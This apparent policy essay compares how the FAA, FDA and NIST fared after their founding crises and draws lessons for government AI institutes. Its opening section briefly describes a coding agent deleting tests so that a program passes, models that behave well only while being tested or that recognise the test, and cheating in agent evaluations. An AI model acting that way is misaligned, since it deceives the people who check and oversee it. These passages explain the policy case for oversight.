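# How the FAA, FDA, NIST and nuclear regulators outlasted their founding crises, and what this implies for government AI institutes

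## Why an AI institute might lose its founding reason

An AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on them, usually without power to approve or block them. Governments began setting up such bodies in 2023. The American one, which has changed its name twice since, is a small unit within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its staff sign voluntary agreements with AI developers, lead unclassified evaluations of models (tests of what a model can do or tends to do), look for backdoors in foreign systems and help industry write voluntary standards. In October 2026, for example, the AI company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) that came out of a partnership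 with CAISSI. It is meant to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

CAISI also has a role in the Trump administration's framework for testing the most capable models before deployment, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. But its agreements with developers are voluntary, and it lacks approval power, the legal authority to keep a product off the market or a plant out of operation until the agency agrees.

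Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. It differs from misuse, where the system does what a user wants but the user intends harm. Someone who coaxes a nerve agent recipe out of a chatbot is misusing it. A coding agent that deletes a program's tests when asked to make the program pass them is mildly misaligned. The severe case is a capable system that behaves well during testing and pursues other aims afterwards.

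The case for funding a public body to look for misalignment is that capable models may acquire aims nobody intended, and that developers may fail to notice or may release the model anyway because a competitor is close behind. Outsiders would bear much of the harm, so somebody without a stake in the release should be able to check. Evidence that alignment is easy would refute the first claim and most of the second. For example, ordinary training methods might reliably give models the intended aims over many generations, and the models might behave the same way in use as they did in tests. A legislator could then fairly ask why the state should duplicate checks that every developer passes.

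Part of the case for an institute would survive, because a model that faithfully obeys its user will also obey a malicious one unless its developer has trained it to refuse. NIST already describes CAISI's evaluations as focused on "demonstrable risks" and names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which are mainly matters of misuse. CAISI's research blog also has a post on cheating in evaluations of AI agents, which is closer to misalignment, so an institute with this portfolio would lose one reason to exist but keep others.

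All this is hypothetical. Nobody has shown that alignment is easy, and the AI incidents of 2026 have kept people worried. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, describes growing public anxiety over reports of out-of-control AI agents. In September, after reports of systems eluding their makers' control, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing". Yet the same story reports that CAISSI has no permanent leader, no longer publishes its research, and operates on $10 million a year. Public alarm is evidently not enough to make an institute strong, so an institute could weaken later even if the alarm has not faded.

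Most older technical agencies trace their powers to a founding crisis, a disaster or alarm that led a government to create the agency or greatly expand it. Most have also been through something like the hypothetical already, during quiet periods when no catastrophe in their field drew wide public attention. The AI institutes start from a weaker position in one respect. Governments created them largely in response to a forecast, which could turn out to be wrong, rather than an event such as a plane crash, which remains a fact however safe flying later becomes.

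### Expertise, budget and relevance

Three measures are better than survival for judging how an agency has fared, because an agency can keep its name and building but lose everything else.

Expertise covers the number and quality of an agency's technical staff, their pay relative to industry, their turnover, and how much of the technical work they do themselves. An agency can delegate some of that work by having a regulated firm's employees carry out checks on its behalf. Delegation can spare the agency a great deal of routine work, but if it goes far enough, nobody at the agency will be able to tell whether the firm's checks are any good.

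The size, source and stability of an agency's budget all matter. An appropriation is money a legislature votes to an agency, usually year by year, so a legislature that has lost interest can let it shrink without ever deciding to. User fees, which regulated firms pay towards the cost of their own regulation, can sustain an agency through years of legislative indifference, but they make it depend on the firms it oversees.

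An agency is relevant if it changes decisions, such as when a firm redesigns or withdraws a product because of the agency's work, or a minister follows advice he would otherwise have ignored. Counts of reports and meetings are weak evidence of relevance. Relevance is especially hard to establish for a body without approval power, because a firm that fixes a fault after a government test can always claim it would have fixed the fault anyway.

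### Five theories of what happens when attention fades

Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, gave the best-known account of how public interest in a problem rises and fades, which he called the issue-attention cycle. At first only experts and interest groups worry. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are confident that society can solve the problem soon. Next people learn what they would have to give up to solve it. Some get discouraged, some stop thinking about it, others grow bored, and attention shifts to a newer issue. After that, the problem gets little attention apart from occasional revivals of interest. Downs thought a problem likely to follow this course if most people do not suffer from it directly, if the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and if it is not exciting, or no longer is. Misalignment would fit that description well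 once the incidents stopped.

Downs thought that public attention fades, but that institutions governments create at the height of alarm "almost always persist" and the problem continues to receive more effort than it did before it was discovered. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran most of the American War on Poverty. But the Nixon administration tried to dismantle the office in 1973, the year after the article appeared, and the Reagan administration finished dismantling it in 1981, though most of its programmes continued in another department.

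Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, coded 2,071 foundings, closures and replacements of US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. A burst of foundings was typically followed by replacements, in which a new body took over a similar task. In commerce, replacements made up 38 per cent of all events in the 1930s and 76 per cent in the 1940s. Across five policy areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, activity averaged 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before it, which supports Downs. But an agency that carries on unchanged produces no event, so these counts show that governments returned to a subject, not whether any given agency kept its people or its money. Peters and Hogwood also doubted that crises set off by outside events, such as wars and energy shortages, would follow the cycle in the same way as Downs's social problems.

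*Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (Bernstein, 1955) focuses on the regulators rather than the public, which was Downs's subject. It describes a commission's life cycle as gestation, youth, maturity and old age. A reform movement wins a statute and disperses, believing the fight is over. The young commission is zealous but inexperienced, and it faces firms that are still organised and have good lawyers. Without its old allies, it needs the firms' cooperation to do its daily work, and it comes to follow precedent out of habit. As *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity* (Meier and Plumlee, 1978) summarises it, ageing agencies become rigid, lose general political support and end up captured, meaning that they serve the industry they oversee instead of the public.

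The weak point of the life-cycle theory is the role it gives to age. Weingast (1978), in *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture*, proposed that producers dominate an agency once the broad public no longer rewards politicians at elections for attending to it, and that this can reverse when the public cares again. He compared the rival explanations against the appropriations Congress gave several agencies. His results, which he called tentative, favoured his own model over the life cycle. If he is right, a quiet period is dangerous to a young agency as well as an old one, and the damage is reversible.

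The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. A few firms each have much at stake in a rule, so they organise, lobby and donate to get it. In return for their support, they obtain subsidies, control over prices, or barriers to new competitors. Millions of consumers each lose too little to bother resisting. Stigler therefore rejected the idea that regulators start out serving the public and decline later. On his account, a quiet period changes little because the public never controlled the regulator.

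Stigler's evidence does not establish the general claim. According to a critique in ProMarket (2021), he treated a benefit to industry as a kind of proof that industry had shaped the policy. But a neutral regulator may also clear established firms' products faster because it knows more about those firms. Showing that an agency was captured therefore requires signs of influence, such as a decision that changed after pressure and against the advice of technical staff, rather than just a list of who gained.

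The fourth theory concerns the legislators who supervise agencies. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguished two kinds of oversight. In "police patrols", according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, Congress itself reads documents, commissions scientific studies, observes field operations and holds hearings, all of which is expensive. With "fire alarms", it sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups watch the agency and complain. McCubbins and Schwartz defended fire alarms as a sensible way to save resources, where others had seen neglect. But fire alarms work only if the people at risk can see that something is wrong. Firms notice a slow or expensive regulator immediately, while passengers don't know when regulation has saved them from a crash. In a quiet period, most complaints are therefore likely to come from the regulated firms.

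Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, offered the most hopeful theory in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) and *Reputation and Power* (2010). He argued that agencies gain autonomy by building a reputation for doing something valuable that nobody else can do as well. They need that reputation among several audiences, including scientists, professionals, firms, the press and legislators. Politicians then defer to the agency because they would lose support by attacking it. An agency can earn this reputation in a catastrophe, but also through useful daily work, which continues in quiet years.

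The theories lead to different expectations for a quiet period. Some of these the originals state and others follow from the mechanisms.

| Theory | What a quiet period should bring | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Downs: issue-attention cycle | The agency survives with less attention and money than at the peak, though more than before the crisis | Closure with no successor, or steady growth without fresh alarm |
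| Bernstein: life cycle | Relevance declines with age as staff stop challenging firms; political support for the budget weakens too | An old agency that still overrules its industry |
| Stigler: capture | Decisions go on favouring established firms, which defend the agency's budget while it suits them | Decisions that cost the industry dearly while the public is looking elsewhere |
| McCubbins and Schwartz: patrols and alarms | Legislators ignore the agency until someone complains, and most complaints concern cost and delay | Regular, searching oversight with no complaint behind it |
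| Carpenter: reputation | Staff, money and influence hold up if outside audiences still value the work | A respected agency that loses them without having failed |

### The problem of prevention

A lack of news can also help an agency survive. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) models a politician who must decide whether to abolish an agency but has little evidence, since agencies seldom make the news and the news is usually bad. Because abolition is hard to reverse, the politician does better to wait and learn. The risk of closure should therefore start low, rise as evidence comes in, and fall again for agencies that have proved sound. Among US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, the risk peaked at five years, an age that an AI institute opened in 2023 would reach in 2028. High deficits lowered the risk, which fits the model because closing an agency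 costs money in the short run. However, the model covers only doubts about the agency itself, whereas evidence that alignment is easy would raise doubts about whether the danger it guards against was real.

A quiet period cannot settle that doubt by itself. It may show that the agency works, that the danger was small, or that nobody looked. Let *d* be the number of serious accidents a year that would happen without the agency, *p* the share the agency prevents, and *s* the share of the remainder that comes to light. The public then sees accidents at the rate

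*r* = *d* × (1 − *p*) × *s*

and, if accidents strike independently at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is e^(−*rt*). Take some invented figures. In one country the danger is one accident every ten years (*d* = 0.1), the agency prevents 80 per cent of them, and everything that happens comes out. In another the agency prevents nothing, but the danger is only one accident in fifty years. In a third the danger is again one in ten years, the agency is useless, and four accidents in five stay hidden. All three have *r* = 0.02, and in each the chance of ten years without a visible accident is about 82 per cent. A decade of calm therefore gives no reason to prefer one explanation to another. It counts only against a fourth possibility, a real danger with a useless agency and full disclosure, and not heavily even there, since such a country would still enjoy ten quiet years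 37 per cent of the time.

Because the record is so uninformative, people can choose the explanation that suits them. Agencies favour the first and regulated firms the second. Few people favour the third, because it embarrasses both agencies and firms. An agency that proclaims its success also risks losing public attention, because people who believe a problem is under control have good reason to turn to something else.

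Better evidence comes from precursor events, the minor failures and near misses that show how a serious accident could happen. They are far more frequent than disasters, and an agency that collects them can better judge whether disasters are rare because prevention works or because the danger is small. If it finds many and firms change their designs as a result, prevention is probably helping. If it finds few after a thorough search, the danger may be small, but finding few after barely searching is not evidence of that. Similarly, evaluations that find no misaligned behaviour in an AI model support the view that alignment is easy only if the testers had the skill and access to find such behaviour, and if the model did not behave well merely because it recognised the test.

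## The FAA: aviation safety between accidents

Civil aviation has collected reports of precursor events for half a century, and its American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has been through a quiet period of almost sixteen years. The FAA writes the safety rules for civil flying in the United States and runs air traffic control. An airliner cannot carry passengers until the FAA, or someone acting for it, has certified both the design and the individual aircraft. AI institutes usually lack this approval power.

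The FAA's founding crisis came on 30 June 1956, when two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, in airspace where no controller was responsible for keeping them apart, killing all 128 people on board. After two more collisions in the spring of 1958, each between a military jet and an airliner, Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act, which put one new agency, the FAA, in charge of the airspace and the safety rules. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which also regulated fares, continued to investigate accidents until Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967. Since 1975 the NTSB has been independent of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA.

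The NTSB establishes the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it cannot make anyone adopt them. The Department of Transportation must answer each recommendation within 90 days, and the NTSB publicly grades the FAA's response. The NTSB's lack of formal power makes it more like an AI institute than the FAA is. After every major crash, NTSB investigators write a detailed account of the FAA's own mistakes, and they gain nothing from protecting the agency's reputation.

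The FAA gets most of its money from the Airport and Airway Trust Fund, which Congress set up in 1970 and funds with taxes on flying: 7.5 per cent of the domestic ticket price, a flat charge for each leg, and taxes on international trips, cargo and fuel. Passengers bear most of the cost, whereas drug companies pay the fees that support the FDA's drug review. Revenue rises with traffic, so a long run of safe years tends to increase it.

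Congress must still appropriate the fund's money each year and renew the taxes and programmes every few years. When Congress missed a renewal in the summer of 2011, the FAA sent nearly 4,000 employees home for two weeks and the government lost several hundred million dollars in taxes. In April 2013, across-the-board budget cuts forced the agency to furlough air traffic controllers. Flights ran late, and Congress passed a remedy within a week. This is the "fire alarm" oversight that McCubbins and Schwartz described. It protects some functions much better than others, because travellers notice a shortage of controllers the same day but have no way to notice a shortage of inspectors.

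### Safety work as accidents grew rare

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The FAA responded in 1975 with a programme for reporting such incidents. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no enforcement power over pilots, took over the reports. Its analysts remove names before sharing a report. Pilots also have a selfish reason to report their mistakes, because the FAA waives the penalty for most unintentional violations if they file within ten days.

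Later programmes filled gaps in this one. Airlines began to search data from routine flights for signs of trouble, such as an approach flown too fast. This reveals mistakes that crews did not report or notice. Airlines also set up internal reporting schemes in which a committee from the company, the union and the FAA decides what to do about each report.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team turned this material into a programme of work. It began in response to two crashes in 1996, of a ValuJet DC-9 in Florida and a TWA 747 off Long Island, which killed 340 people. *A Stellar CAST* (Matthews, 2007) describes the commissions that followed, one of which set a goal in February 1997 of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 per cent within ten years. According to Bozin, in *Commercial Aviation Safety Team*, the airlines' association, Boeing and the pilots' union had founded a joint safety group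 that January. The FAA adopted the 80 per cent target in its Safer Skies initiative of April 1998. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in 2000 that the FAA had also brought industry experts into committees for each branch of aviation.

The team studied past accidents, listed what had contributed to each, proposed remedies, and ranked them by how much risk they would remove and how feasible they were. Airlines and manufacturers then adopted the chosen remedies voluntarily. Many of the early measures addressed crashes in which a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground. As these accidents became rare, the team had fewer crashes to learn from and turned to the reporting and flight-data programmes for early signs of new risks.

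According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*, the fatality risk of American commercial aviation fell 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. The original target used a slightly different measure, the fatal accident rate, which counts a crash once whether it kills one passenger or all of them. Fatality risk weights each crash by the share of people on board who died. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) covers 65 accidents, which by this weighting are equivalent to 13.9 crashes that killed everyone on board.

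It is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to the team. The FAA itself gives some of the credit to new aircraft and regulations. Flying was also getting safer everywhere. *Steady Improvement* (Werfelman, 2024) reports that a passenger's risk of dying on a scheduled flight had roughly halved in every decade for five decades. If American risk had followed that trend, it would have fallen to 50 per cent of its 1998 level, but it fell to 17 per cent. However, the period began soon after some very bad years, which makes later figures look better by comparison. The team probably helped, and it worked hardest on safety when the public had largely stopped thinking about the subject.

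The quiet period began after 12 February 2009, when a Colgan Air turboprop crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. The victims' families lobbied Congress, which in 2010 required airline co-pilots to have far more flying experience. For almost sixteen years after the crash, no US passenger airline had another major disaster, though single passengers died in accidents in 2018 and 2019. The FAA set out to halve the risk again between 2010 and 2025, but deaths were so rare that a single crash could decide whether it met that goal.

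### Delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

For decades, the FAA and its predecessor delegated design checks to individual engineers inside the manufacturers. The manufacturers paid these engineers, but the FAA chose them, and they dealt directly with its staff. In 2005 the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization, under which it authorises a unit within the company to do this work, and company managers choose and supervise the unit's members. Boeing received this authority in 2009.

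Delegation affected who understood the aircraft, because engineers learn a flight-control system by working through the ways it can fail. The manufacturer's engineers did most of that work, while FAA engineers read more summaries. GAO had already warned in 1993 that the FAA was delegating up to 95 per cent of certification work without defining which critical parts its own staff should do, and that those staff were falling behind the technology.

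Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which could push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. The first version acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, needed signals from two kinds of sensor, and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds. The new version could move the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time, repeatedly, on a signal from a single vane that measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air. If the vane failed, MCAS could keep forcing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

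Knowledge of MCAS was scattered within the FAA. Some staff involved in flight tests knew about the low-speed version, but the group that decided what pilots needed to learn believed that MCAS would operate only in rare high-speed conditions. In 2016 that group agreed to let Boeing leave the software out of the pilots' manual. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group, though a jury later acquitted the one who was charged. The FAA had also delegated approval of the relevant safety assessment to a unit within Boeing. A panel of regulators from ten jurisdictions, which the FAA convened in 2019, concluded that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete system and that Boeing had given the FAA information about it in fragments.

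The most detailed account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, so its political judgements call for some caution, but it draws on many internal documents. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to a faulty MCAS activation within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the outcome catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this test, and the investigators found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 per cent of the respondents with this authority reported undue pressure.

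The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) recounts that a Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed the following March, killing 157. Between the crashes, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. After the second crash, China grounded the MAX within a day and Europe soon followed, but the FAA waited until 13 March. Foreign regulators had traditionally deferred to the FAA on American aircraft, but they stopped when they saw how it had used its authority. On Carpenter's theory, the reputation behind that deference was among the agency's main assets.

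The House investigators described two decisions at one FAA office that suggest the agency was captured by its industry, though they do not show that the whole agency served it. FAA specialists wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables in case an engine broke apart, and other specialists objected to a change in the 787's lightning protection. In both cases, FAA managers sided with Boeing.

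Congress had also told the FAA to delegate more fully to authorised manufacturers and to justify any functions it held back, in a law that President Trump signed on 5 October 2018, 24 days before the Lion Air crash. Manufacturers had long complained about slow certification, and few others were complaining during a quiet period.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 reversed part of this. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems such as MCAS and gives the FAA a say in who may act on its behalf inside a company. Before delegating decisions about critical or novel design features, the FAA must check the assumptions behind them, including those about how pilots will react. The act also protects whistleblowers and forbids company managers to interfere with delegated staff. After a deadline in December 2022, the FAA could no longer certify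 new airliners without a modern crew-alerting system. Two further versions of the MAX were going to miss the deadline, and Congress exempted them that month, less than four years after the second crash.

### The 2025 collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. It was the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

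The helicopter was following Route 4, which ran along the Potomac under the approach to runway 33. A helicopter over the eastern bank, at the route's maximum recommended height of 200 feet, would pass about 75 feet below an arriving airliner. The margin shrank if the helicopter strayed west or the airliner came in low. Controllers relied on helicopter pilots to see the airliners and keep clear of them, even at night.

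Many warnings preceded the collision. KBIA (2025), a public radio station, reported that the NTSB counted 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and commercial aircraft near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, a period with 944,179 commercial operations. In 85 cases, about one every two weeks, the aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the NTSB chair's testimony to Congress, reproduced the final report's analysis and laid out what each data system had recorded.

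| Source of data | What it recorded near the airport | What happened to it before the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports to their airlines | 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes, February 2020 to October 2024 | Airlines and the FAA reviewed reports without recognising a growing collision risk |
| Cockpit collision-avoidance alerts picked up on the ground | About 15 a month within 10 nautical miles, April 2023 to March 2025 | The national safety-data programme had access but did not actively monitor them |
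| Radar data | 348 passes within 500 feet on two helicopter routes, January 2018 to February 2025 | The FAA did not use the data to track close encounters |
| An automated system for spotting risky operations | 874 preliminary reports, June 2022 to May 2025 | FAA reviewers classified none as a near midair collision |

The last row is the most revealing, even though its dates run past the crash. The FAA had built a system to identify risk by objective criteria, but its reviewers judged the reports subjectively and mostly asked whether anyone had broken a rule, which usually nobody had. At the NTSB's hearing, an FAA official said that "most of the operations that we looked into were actually compliant", as CBS News reported. Checking for compliance could not reveal the danger because the rules themselves allowed aircraft to pass so close.

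Some of the airport's controllers had understood the problem. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or abolishing that stretch of Route 4. They repeated the proposal in later years, and members recalled that senior management never explained why nothing was done. They also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the agency refused because it used that term for hazards on the ground. FAA rules required annual reviews of such routes, but the agency could not produce any record of reviews for these.

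Homendy also described staff who feared retaliation for raising safety concerns. One safety specialist would not speak to investigators until her retirement was final. The Army knew even less than the FAA, because it did not routinely analyse flight data from its helicopters, and the brigade involved had no reports from its pilots of near midair collisions.

Unlike with the MAX, the FAA could not blame delegation for this failure, because it ran the control tower, designed the helicopter route and held much of the data itself. It had expertise on the spot, but that expertise did not change decisions. Long success made matters worse, because pilots had kept themselves apart so many times that controllers came to expect it.

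Advice from outside the FAA was no more effective. The NTSB had recommended since 2008 that the FAA require ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026). In November 2024, the FAA replied to a narrower NTSB recommendation about air tours that existing requirements were adequate. Two months later, the airliner's crew got only a "Traffic, traffic" warning about 20 seconds before impact. The NTSB found in simulations that ADS-B In could have warned them 59 seconds before impact and shown the helicopter's direction and distance.

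Congress had focused mainly on how many flights the airport could handle. In 2024, Congress authorised five more daily round trips there, over the objections of senators from Virginia and Maryland who warned about congestion and safety.

### Changes after the collision

The FAA closed the dangerous part of Route 4 within weeks, and the NTSB judged that this exceeded its recommendation. Controllers around the airport may no longer rely solely on pilots to see and avoid each other. In December 2025 the FAA's administrator announced a single safety management system for the whole agency, which would replace the separate ones in its branches.

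Changes that required others to pay for equipment took longer. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. The month before, the Senate had unanimously passed a bill requiring ADS-B In. The House voted 264 to 133 for the bill in February 2026, just short of the two-thirds it needed to pass. Fox 5 DC's *What is the ROTOR Act?* reported that the Pentagon had withdrawn its support shortly before the vote. The House then passed its own version by 396 to 10, according to CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*, though victims' families objected that the technology it relied on was not ready.

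On 17 November 2026, at an event those families had organised outside the Capitol, two senators announced agreement on the rules for civilian aircraft. *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (Funk, 2026) reported that the provisions for military aircraft were still unsettled. The NTSB had been making the case for eighteen years, but it took 67 deaths and an organised group of bereaved relatives to bring Congress this far. This fits Downs and Weingast better than any theory in which good technical advice prevails by itself.

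Meanwhile the FAA was returning certification work to Boeing. It had taken over issuing the final airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019, and for 787s in 2022 because of production faults. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, in alternate weeks with the agency. The FAA (2026) reported that Boeing's findings and its own had been comparable over eight months, and it returned the whole task to Boeing from 20 July 2026. In May 2025 the agency had also renewed Boeing's broader delegated authority for three years.

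The FAA must supervise such arrangements with fewer inspectors and engineers. In the 2025 fiscal year it hired 338 safety inspectors and lost 424, and hired 60 safety engineers and lost 91, according to AVweb's *FAA Calls For More Safety Inspectors, Engineers*. It still expects to have 810 engineers by 2035, up from 728 in 2025. A federal audit found a third of posts vacant in the office that oversees United Airlines, according to AVweb's *Audit Finds FAA Oversight Gaps At United*. Managers there had told inspectors to do some checks by video instead of postponing them, as agency policy required. The auditors also found an "overall loss of institutional knowledge", according to the Associated Press' *US audit finds gaps in the FAA's oversight of United Airlines maintenance*.

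Recruitment of controllers has gone better. The FAA hired 2,026 in fiscal 2025, beating its goal, although more than 30 per cent of trainees at its academy had failed the year before and the academy was short of instructors (Katz, 2026, *DOT Launches Audit of FAA Air Traffic Controller Training*). As in 2013, a shortage of controllers delays flights, which gives politicians a reason to fix it before anyone is hurt.

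### Was delegation unavoidable?

Defenders of delegation argue that no government could do all the checking itself. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting administrator, told the Senate in March 2019 that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. European regulators also rely on approved manufacturers for much of this work. An expert committee that the Transportation Department appointed after the crashes concluded in 2020 that the system was sound and that Congress should improve it rather than abandon it.

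The argument is convincing for routine checks. Certifying an airliner involves thousands of them, and duplicating them all would waste scarce engineers. But the argument does not justify delegating the assessment of MCAS, which could move the tail repeatedly if one sensor failed. The FAA could have kept the few decisions where a mistake would be catastrophic, as GAO had in effect urged in 1993. It also needed enough engineers to recognise those decisions. The office overseeing Boeing had a few dozen staff, while about 1,500 Boeing employees held delegated powers.

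Accidents did become rarer while delegation grew, which is the other half of the defence, but better engines, navigation and training could account for the decline whether delegation helped or hurt. The decline that Werfelman reports covers five decades, including many years before manufacturers chose their own delegated staff. A bad certification decision also takes years to show up in accident figures, because most flights use aircraft designed long before. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's fatality figures cover US airlines, so they exclude the 346 deaths in the two MAX crashes, both on foreign airlines, even though the crashes followed the FAA's worst certification failure in decades.

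The alternating weeks at Boeing are better evidence because they allowed a direct comparison between the company's checks and the government's. But the factory presumably knew whose week it was, and a final airworthiness check covers only whether an aircraft matches its approved design, not whether the design is safe. The first MAX aircraft could have passed such a check. An agency can still use this kind of comparison to learn whether it can trust a firm's checks before a crash, provided it keeps enough inspectors to do its half of the work.

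## The FDA: drug review paid for by user fees

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) itself does the kind of checking that the FAA handed over to manufacturers. Drug companies design, run and pay for their own clinical trials, but the FDA's doctors, statisticians and chemists examine the results, often reanalysing them patient by patient. No company may sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it. Since 1992 companies have also paid user fees to fund these reviews, and the fees now cover about three-quarters of the cost.

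Two disasters gave the FDA its power. In the autumn of 1937, a Tennessee firm, S. E. Massengill, dissolved the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and sold the mixture without testing it for safety. More than 100 people died, many of them children. No law required a safety test, and the FDA could seize the stock only because the firm called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. In 1938 Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. But a company could go ahead if the FDA did not object within 60 days, a period the agency could extend to 180.

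Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957, caused severe limb defects in about 10,000 children, very few of them American. A US firm applied to sell it in September 1960. A new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected, but Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had just joined the agency, repeatedly found the safety evidence inadequate and restarted the 60 days. The application was still pending when the German manufacturer withdrew the drug in November 1961. The *Washington Post* told her story in July 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver's bill on drug prices and regulation had stalled, but by October Congress had passed a version without the price controls. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they needed the FDA's approval before selling it.

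The FDA could point to a disaster it had prevented, which agencies can rarely do. West Germany had sold thalidomide, the drug that Kelsey held up. Luck played a part, since her early worries were mainly about nerve damage, not birth defects, but the comparison with West Germany did more for the agency's standing than years without incident could have.

### Approval power and reputation

Approval power gives an agency work whether or not anything has gone wrong, because companies must apply to sell new drugs and the agency must review their applications. FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* shows a steady flow, equivalent to between 117 and 149 full applications in every fiscal year from 2019 to 2025, including during the pandemic. These totals count an application without new clinical data as half. An advisory body has no such regular supply of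 applications to review, which is one attraction of the proposals for an FDA-style AI regulator.

Reviewers also learn by working through the queue. They see data from every company working on a disease, including unpublished failures, whereas each company mostly sees its own.

Carpenter argued in *Reputation and Power* that the law explains only part of the FDA's influence. He distinguished three kinds of power, which were the power to give firms orders, the power to keep products off the market, and the "conceptual" power to define what counts as evidence. For example, FDA officials helped establish the now standard sequence of trials, from small safety studies to large comparisons. In the 1950s, before any statute required it, they also began to consider whether drugs worked, and academic pharmacologists who wanted better drug testing supported them.

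Scientists respected the FDA's technical judgement, and consumer groups and the press admired officials who stood up to companies, as Kelsey had. Lawyers and judges cared whether the agency followed fair procedures. Drug companies feared it but also benefited from it, because doctors trusted drugs it had approved. A firm that expected to file many more applications therefore had good reason to comply with a reviewer's informal request, even one the FDA could not have enforced in court.

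The FDA's reputation is hard to separate from its power to block products, since firms might defer to any agency with that power, respected or not. But that power cannot explain why Congress kept strengthening the FDA, or why regulators in other countries copied its methods.

### From unsafe drugs to slow approval

The 1962 amendments gave the FDA 180 days to decide on an application, but reviews routinely took much longer. In 1973 the pharmacologist William Wardell compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States and found that many had reached American patients years later than British ones, or not at all. He called this the "drug lag". Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated that the amendments had cut the flow of new drugs by more than half without noticeably improving the average drug.

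Defenders of the FDA replied that the flow of new drugs had started to fall before 1962 and had fallen in other countries too. Delay had also spared Americans some harm. Practolol, a heart drug that British doctors prescribed and the FDA had not approved, turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal linings.

Until the 1980s, most of the pressure on the FDA was to be cautious, because the victims of a bad drug were visible, while people who died waiting for a good one usually never knew it existed. AIDS changed this, because patients who expected to die within a year or two followed the research closely and knew which drugs they were waiting for. In October 1988, more than a thousand people, led by the activist group ACT UP, besieged the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. The agency had reviewed and approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in less than four months, but most other drugs took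 far longer, and patients wanted access to them before the trials ended.

This time dying patients as well as companies raised the "fire alarms", and politicians found the patients much harder to ignore. In 1992 the FDA adopted a rule that let it approve drugs for serious diseases based on early signs of benefit, such as a change in a blood test, provided that the company confirmed the benefit later. Not all activists kept pushing for faster approval. In 1994 members of the Treatment Action Group, which had split from ACT UP, urged the FDA to demand a larger trial before approving a new class of AIDS drug, because the early approvals had left patients with little idea of which drugs worked.

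### The bargain of 1992

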